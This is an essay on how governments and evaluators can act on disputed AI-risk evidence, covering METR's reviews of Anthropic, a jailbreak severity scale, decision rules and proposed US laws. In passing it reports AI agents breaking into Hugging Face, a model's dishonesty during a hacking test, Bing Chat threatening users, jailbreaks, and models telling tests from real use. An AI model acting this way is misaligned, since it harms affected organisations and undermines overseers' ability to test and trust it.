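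A company's own account is often not enough to settle why a model misbehaved. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR called for letting investigators run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reports. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

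Reviewers also need expertise and independence. One of Anthropic's own conditions is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Another condition should be that reviewers have the right to tell readers when the company has removed something important.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It had previously rated this risk "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument into numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit harm from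 several kinds of misalignment. This helps a reviewer, who can accept one claim and reject another.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment, published on 20 October. The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no wider access for this review, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. The reviewers said that it removed nothing and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

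Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The public version disclosed gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, but left out specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. After reading the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

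Outsiders therefore learned that the public version made the monitoring look better than it was, though not by how much. They also learned something about how long the conclusion might last. If good safeguards kept the risk low, it might stay low for a somewhat stronger model, but if the risk was low because the model's ability was limited, the next model could make the conclusion obsolete.

METR had much deeper access for a second review, which covered the same report's section on AI speeding up AI research. It saw the private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

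The wording of the public report may have hidden how close the speedup was to a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the report described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version conceded that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

With deeper access, METR was better informed than in October, but readers had less chance of checking its reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the second review, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed what important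 evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Whether confidential review is enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A bank cannot dismiss the supervisors that regulators place in it, so Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to those supervisors fails on the point that matters most to Gyges.

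METR's criticisms in October are some evidence that these ties don't prevent it from publishing unwelcome conclusions. They don't resolve the complaint about authority. An evaluator that relies on a company for access has a reason to avoid offending it, and outsiders can't see the criticisms the evaluator decided not to make.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent reviewer could not simply verify companies' claims about whether people might lose control of AI, because the science has no settled methods. Two experts can look at the same model's behaviour and disagree about what it means. METR's November assessment supports this point, since it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

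Confidential review works best for narrow factual questions, such as whether a transcript exists or whether other models can find the same flaw. For broader judgments, a company could give the same material to a second team chosen by its critics. A finding that both teams reached despite different expectations would be more convincing than one team's finding, and a disagreement would show readers how much the findings depended on judgment.

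### Joint studies and registered protocols

Opponents can also design a study together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. A well-known example concerned money and happiness. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In 2023 they reported that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people, and that the earlier survey had been poor at distinguishing degrees of happiness. Another round of rival papers might not have revealed that both sides were partly right.

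This approach needs two willing sides, an arbiter and a written agreement about which results would count against each side. It fails if one side gains more from continuing the dispute than from resolving it, or if the compromise design tests neither side's claim. AI disputes have the added difficulty that one side often controls the model.

The Fable 5 dispute came closest to a joint study after the recall, when Anthropic went through Amazon's jailbreak report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic then published the comparison with other models in its own announcement. In a true joint study, Amazon might have chosen the comparison models and an outside tester might have run them. The study could also have tested whether someone who got past one safeguard could get past the rest.

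Registering a protocol in advance, as the Active Site researchers did, takes fewer resources and does not require opponents to get along. For a test that a model takes alone, the protocol should also set the number of runs. If the protocol is itself hazardous, the evaluator can leave a sealed copy with a referee and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, as Anthropic did for some of the software flaws Mythos had found.

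A document's fingerprint cannot show how many other documents exist. A company could register 20 secret studies and later reveal only the most flattering one, so the referee must also know how many studies there were. Registration also cannot correct a badly chosen measure.

### Government institutes as referees

A government institute can examine secret evidence without a commercial interest in the answer. This is partly why AISI's tests of Mythos in April 2026 were persuasive. To settle disputes, an institute needs skilled staff, secure facilities, access to the model without its usual safeguards, and freedom to publish findings that embarrass ministers.

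Governments can also be parties to a dispute. The US testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5. The public knows CAISI's favourable opinion of the model's safeguards mainly through Anthropic's paraphrase, and findings relayed by one party to a dispute cannot do much to settle it.

AISI had a different conflict of interest over the July hacking test, because it was investigating an incident that its own set-up had made possible. It had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. AISI and Anthropic each analysed the incident and published their reports side by side. Because AISI had some reason to blame the model and Anthropic had some reason to blame the test, Anthropic's description of its own model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" is more informative. Publishing together also meant that neither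 could wait to see the other's public account before writing its own, though they may have shared drafts.

### Dated public corrections

When a check finds an error, readers need to see what changed and when. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic planned to revise its report, and METR wrote an updated review to match. METR kept both reviews public and directed readers to the first, which assessed the report as METR had received it. METR (2026) had done the same in March with a report on sabotage risk.

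Despite the error, METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this and relied partly on its own tests instead. A good correction should distinguish flaws in the evidence from errors in the conclusion, because people often treat the first as proof of the second.

The MIT business school handled its ransomware paper less well. It took the paper down before a revision was ready, so readers could not compare the disputed version with a corrected one. Even a clear correction may reach fewer people than the original claim, so evaluators should send it directly to officials who relied on the finding, instead of only updating a web page.

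### The draft jailbreak severity scale

Some disputes last because the two sides have no common way to describe a secret finding. In July 2026, after the recall, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. With such a scale, a company could tell the public how serious a jailbreak was without explaining how to perform it.

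An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on one vulnerability | Works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public or very easy to find |

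The total gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

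One example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that let a model find the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

Capability gain is another name for uplift, so the scale starts with the question critics asked about the 2023 chatbot exercise. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the jailbreak behind the recall would probably be a CJS-0. That rating would vindicate Anthropic, so there is good reason for someone outside the company to calculate it.

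Companies using the scale would grade their own products, and the rule against lowering a score gives only partial protection. A company could start with a low score by choosing unusually capable tools for comparison, and a score of zero for capability gain ends the process. The discoverability score also relies on guesses about what attackers know. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher has kept secret scores zero for discoverability, even though a criminal may have found it independently.

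Amazon's involvement helps a little, since it both invests in Anthropic and reported the disputed jailbreak, but it is not a neutral judge either. It would be better for the AI company, the person who found the jailbreak and an outside institute to score it separately. They could publish all three scores and name the tools used for comparison, which would show the source of most disagreements without revealing the jailbreak.

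### The first day, month and year

On the day someone challenges a finding, the evaluator should save the exact model version, the settings, the prompts and every transcript, including those of failed attempts, before anyone updates the model. The evaluator should then record whether the critics dispute the facts, the measure, the comparison with other tools, the link to real harm, or the motives of the people making the claim. If the finding exposes a danger to particular people or organisations, the evaluator should tell them first. It can then give everyone else a short, dated notice of what is in dispute and when to expect an update, and it should also send this notice to officials who are considering a restriction.

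The first month is for checks that do not need a new trial. The evaluator can rerun the test often enough to detect the reported behaviour, try it on weaker public models, and include cases where nothing is wrong. Critics should choose some of the comparisons. Meanwhile, an outside reviewer with confidential access can examine one narrow question and report whether any withheld evidence changed the answer.

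Urgent repairs should not wait for agreement about causes. On 31 August, a month after disclosing its three incidents, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It described changes the company had already made while its own analysis continued and an independent review was still being planned. The company attributed the incidents to poor operational security and problems with the models' behaviour. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which is a good reason to label any explanation at this stage provisional.

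Within a year, the evaluator should decide with the critics whether an important decision still depends on the answer. If so, they can register a protocol, agree to publish whatever they find, and run a joint study or a new trial on current models. The evaluator should then state whether the original claim stands, needs narrowing or was wrong, and keep the earlier versions available. If nobody has been able to run the necessary test, the evaluator should say that the question remains open and name the access, money or expertise that was missing.

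## How to make policy on evidence that may not hold

Officials often have to decide before anyone has run a joint study or a new trial. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy.

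### How much evidence should come first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several different reasons people give for wanting governments to wait. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of older computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a narrower position in 2024, asking for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, which would still allow cheap and reversible ones on weaker evidence.

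Casper and colleagues reply that the missing evidence will not appear on its own, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, and a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster.

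Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco industry's defenders. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that a demand for more research can be a delaying tactic, but people also make that demand in good faith. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had business interests in AI that their article did not disclose. That complaint is fair, but it does not refute the researchers' argument.

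The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to test their models and keep records. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce the evidence everyone says is missing.

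The two camps are closer than this quarrel suggests. In 2025 all 17 researchers, with three others, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*. They argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Bommasani and Casper both later joined the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The camps still disagree about how likely a finding must be to be true before a government restricts anything because of it.

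### A simple decision rule

One answer is to compare the harm a measure can be expected to prevent with what the measure costs. A government should act if

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the finding holds, *H* is the monthly harm if it does, *s* is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and *C* is the measure's monthly cost, in the same units as the harm.

Suppose a finding has a 0.3 chance of being right, the harm it warns of would be 100 a month, and a measure costing 10 a month would prevent half of that harm. The expected benefit is 15 a month, so the government should act, even though the finding is probably wrong. The break-even chance is 10 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 0.2. If a failed replication then lowers the chance to 0.1, the expected benefit falls to 5 and the government should lift the measure. The earlier decision would still not have been an overreaction,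 because the expected benefit exceeded the cost when it was made.

A failed replication should lower the chance that the original finding holds, and by more if the replication had high statistical power. Suppose it had a 75% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that didn't exist. It would then fail 25% of the time if the finding holds and 95% of the time if it doesn't. A starting chance of 0.3 means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.25/0.95 gives odds of about 0.11, or a chance of about 0.1.

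A weaker study should change much less. The Active Site trial had a 29% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success rate. A replication with that power would fail 71% of the time even if the effect were real. Its failure would therefore lower the chance that the effect is real only from 0.3 to 0.24, and the measure should stay. With these numbers, a failed replication justifies lifting the measure only if its power was at least about 45%.

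| Situation | Chance the finding holds | Share of harm prevented | Expected benefit (cost is 10) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original finding | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | Act |
| Replication with 75% power fails | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | Lift |
| Replication with 29% power fails | 0.24 | 0.5 | 12 | Keep |
| Finding is certain, but other tools do the same | 1 | 0.05 | 5 | Do not act |

The Fable 5 dispute resembles the last row. If other public models could find the same flaws, withdrawing one model would prevent very little harm, even if the finding was sound.

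### What the rule leaves out

The rule is only as reliable as its inputs, and nobody knows how much harm a rare disaster would do. Raising the assumed harm from 100 to 10,000 lowers the break-even chance from 0.2 to 0.002, so anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here. The rule can't settle such a dispute, but applying it requires each side to say which number it rejects.

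It also treats each month separately, although some harms are permanent. A government that fails to adopt a rule this month can adopt it next month, but it can't undo a pandemic or recall a model's weights once a company has published them. If waiting would remove the chance to act at all, a government may be right to act even when the probability that the finding is true is below the break-even figure. Restrictions can also do permanent damage. A laboratory that loses its staff during a funding pause may never rebuild the team.

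Changing policy also takes money and work. If setting up the measure in the first example costs 20, a net benefit of 5 a month takes four months to recover that, so a government that expects to lift the measure sooner should probably not introduce it. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 rules on pathogen research when President Trump ordered a replacement.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a measure unless officials renew it, which limits the waste if the finding behind it is false. A measure that costs 10 units a month would then waste 30 units if it expired after three months, but 360 if it ran for three years, as the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding did.

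The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would apply this idea to AI. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgment and would lapse after at most 45 days. The Secretary could not issue a second one against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

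Every order would also have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic says the letter that led to the Fable 5 recall did not describe the security concern.

Past cases suggest that a time limit helps only if the restriction ends when officials do nothing. Trump's order of May 2025 set a deadline for the new pathogen rules, but officials missed it and the suspension continued, so the tuberculosis projects stayed paused. An expiry clause would have let the researchers resume work despite the delay. People can still keep extending a temporary measure, as happened with the flu scientists' 60-day moratorium of 2012, which lasted about a year.

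An expiry date can end a useful protection if a divided government can't agree to renew it. Expiry dates therefore work better for restrictions on a particular model, which may be obsolete within months, than for long-term duties. A company has little reason to invest in equipment to meet a long-term duty if the rule may soon disappear.

A decision not to regulate can also have a time limit. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. After that, states could have acted if the federal approach had failed.

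### Set review points

At a review point, officials have to re-examine the evidence, but the measure does not end automatically. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier finding that a company was managing its risks acceptably, the assessor would have seven days to say so. The government could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which would make replication a routine part of the law.

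The developer would still hire its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. The bill partly addresses this with licences, conflict-of-interest rules and an annual study by Congress's audit office of how independent the assessors are.

A review can easily become a formality. Officials can reduce that risk by saying in advance which results would change their minds. When they restrict a model because of a jailbreak, for instance, they could promise to lift the restriction if two outside testers get the same results from models that anyone can use.

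### Rules that require testing and disclosure

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. They call the downside of registering a few models unnecessarily "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI.

A low cost does not by itself justify a disclosure rule. If the finding has a 0.3 chance of holding and the harm would be 100 a month, a rule that costs 1 a month and directly prevents 2% of the harm has an expected benefit of only 0.6 a month. The stronger argument for disclosure is that it improves later decisions. In the first example, acting on the uncertain finding brings an expected net benefit of 5 a month. A government that knew whether the finding was true would act only if it was, and its net benefit would average 0.3 × (50 − 10),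 or 12. Certainty would therefore be worth up to 7 a month. After the failed replication, it would still be worth up to 4, so a government that lifts a restriction may have good reason to keep paying for tests.

Real tests are far from conclusive. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A compulsory test could then give officials false confidence.

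Companies may also avoid finding out about risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses not to write down possible dangers, because the documents may help someone sue them. This is a good argument for compulsory records, since under a voluntary system the companies that document problems most honestly take on the most legal risk.

Opponents of process rules worry that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. That is mostly right, although lawmakers can also misread what companies disclose.

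Such rules have broad support among scientists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, asks policymakers to set up "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for the leading developers.

### Measures worth taking whichever side is right

Some measures are useful even if the disputed finding is false. Suppose a measure costs 10 a month and prevents ordinary harm worth 8, leaving 2 to recover. If it would also halve a disputed harm worth 100 a month, it breaks even when the chance that this harm is real is 4%, compared with 20% without the ordinary benefit. The decision to adopt it may then hardly depend on settling the dispute over the evidence.

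DNA screening may be worth adopting even if the disputed evidence doesn't hold, because people could misuse DNA they ordered long before chatbots existed. The same may be true of paying people to repair software, since attackers could use the flaws Mythos found whether or not Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities.

Supporters still have to show that the ordinary benefits exist, because it is easy to claim that a policy they already favour is "worth doing anyway". Such measures may also do little about the danger that prompted them. Faster repairs, for example, would not help much against a model that finds and exploits flaws before anyone can fix them.

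### Whether false alarms cause backlash

A measure adopted on weak evidence may also lead people to stop believing later warnings. The usual example in AI is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger or wanted publicity.

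GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards, and the fear of it looks excessive. But OpenAI had presented the staged release as an experiment to be reviewed within six months, and other researchers had to wait only nine months. Officials still listened to AI companies afterward, since they responded to Anthropic's warning about Mythos within days. They might have acted even sooner without GPT-2, but there is no evidence of that.

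Sceptics now use Mythos itself as an example. About two months after the announcement, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended and that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model anyway. His verdict, like the industry's in May, came too early to settle the matter.

David Sacks's remark about the "boy who cried wolf" reflects the general theory that repeated alarms use up trust before a real danger arrives. Sacks himself is a poor example of someone who lost trust this way, because he was already accusing Anthropic of seeking self-serving regulation in 2025, before Mythos existed. The wolf also eventually comes in the fable, so a discredited warning is not evidence of safety.

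Researchers have studied this effect most closely with tornado warnings. In the early 2010s, about three in four US tornado warnings were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places).

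*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and reached a different conclusion. The actual share of warnings in a county that were false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

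Simmons and Sutter used data on real casualties, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths. Lim and colleagues asked people about their behaviour, and people may not do in a storm what they tell a researcher. A regional survey by Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) partly links the two results. People who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would act on a future warning, but their perceptions of accuracy depended only partly on how accurate the warnings had been.

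A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Participants used forecasts of freezing temperatures to decide whether to salt roads. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that one group received 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations to salt, compared with a normal level of 29 in 45. The group with more false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, though the effect was moderate.

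False alarms therefore sometimes reduce trust. The results apply only loosely to AI. People know within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but they may argue for years about an AI warning. The weather service also has no product to sell, so forecasters do not face the suspicion that AI companies do.

These studies give officials little reason to suppress a well-founded warning for fear of backlash, but good reason to explain how uncertain it is. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises that an agency issuing a warning can reduce scepticism by being open. In the road-salt experiment, warnings worked best when they included a probability (PR Newswire: *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*). An official who says there is a 30% chance that a finding is right can later lift a restriction without having to admit to a false claim.

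### The US proposals of late 2026

By the summer of 2026, the policy debate had moved from disclosure towards powers to stop a model. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency rules were no longer enough, and cited Mythos as evidence. On 23 July, two days after the FRONTIER Act's summary, members of both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, Baeza Garcia (2026) links the bill to that month's break-in by OpenAI's agents. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's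 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. The government could also block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

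The testing proposals are easier to justify on disputed evidence because they would help settle the disputes. Blocking a release is harder to justify, though officials can test the finished model first. The FRONTIER Act would allow a block only if the danger involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Help with making a weapon counts only if that help is not otherwise publicly available. If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have met this standard. The bill would also forbid federal officials from using other powers against a model on these grounds, although they could still argue that an export control rested on a different concern, such as foreign military use.

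Blocking training is the hardest option to justify, because the model does not exist yet and officials would have to rely on tests of earlier models and forecasts of what the next one could do. If they blocked the training, they might never learn whether the forecast was right. A fixed waiting period avoids part of this problem, because it gives evaluators time to study the existing model and ends without anyone having to prove that the next one is safe. It would still slow companies that had done nothing wrong, and foreign rivals might not wait.

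None of these proposals had become law by early December. In September, Congress was far from agreement and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. The Congress elected in November is more open to strict rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the threat of a veto will lead to light-touch legislation. Testing and disclosure rules fit that description better than a power to block training. California and New York already have some of these rules, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the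 AI Exponential*.
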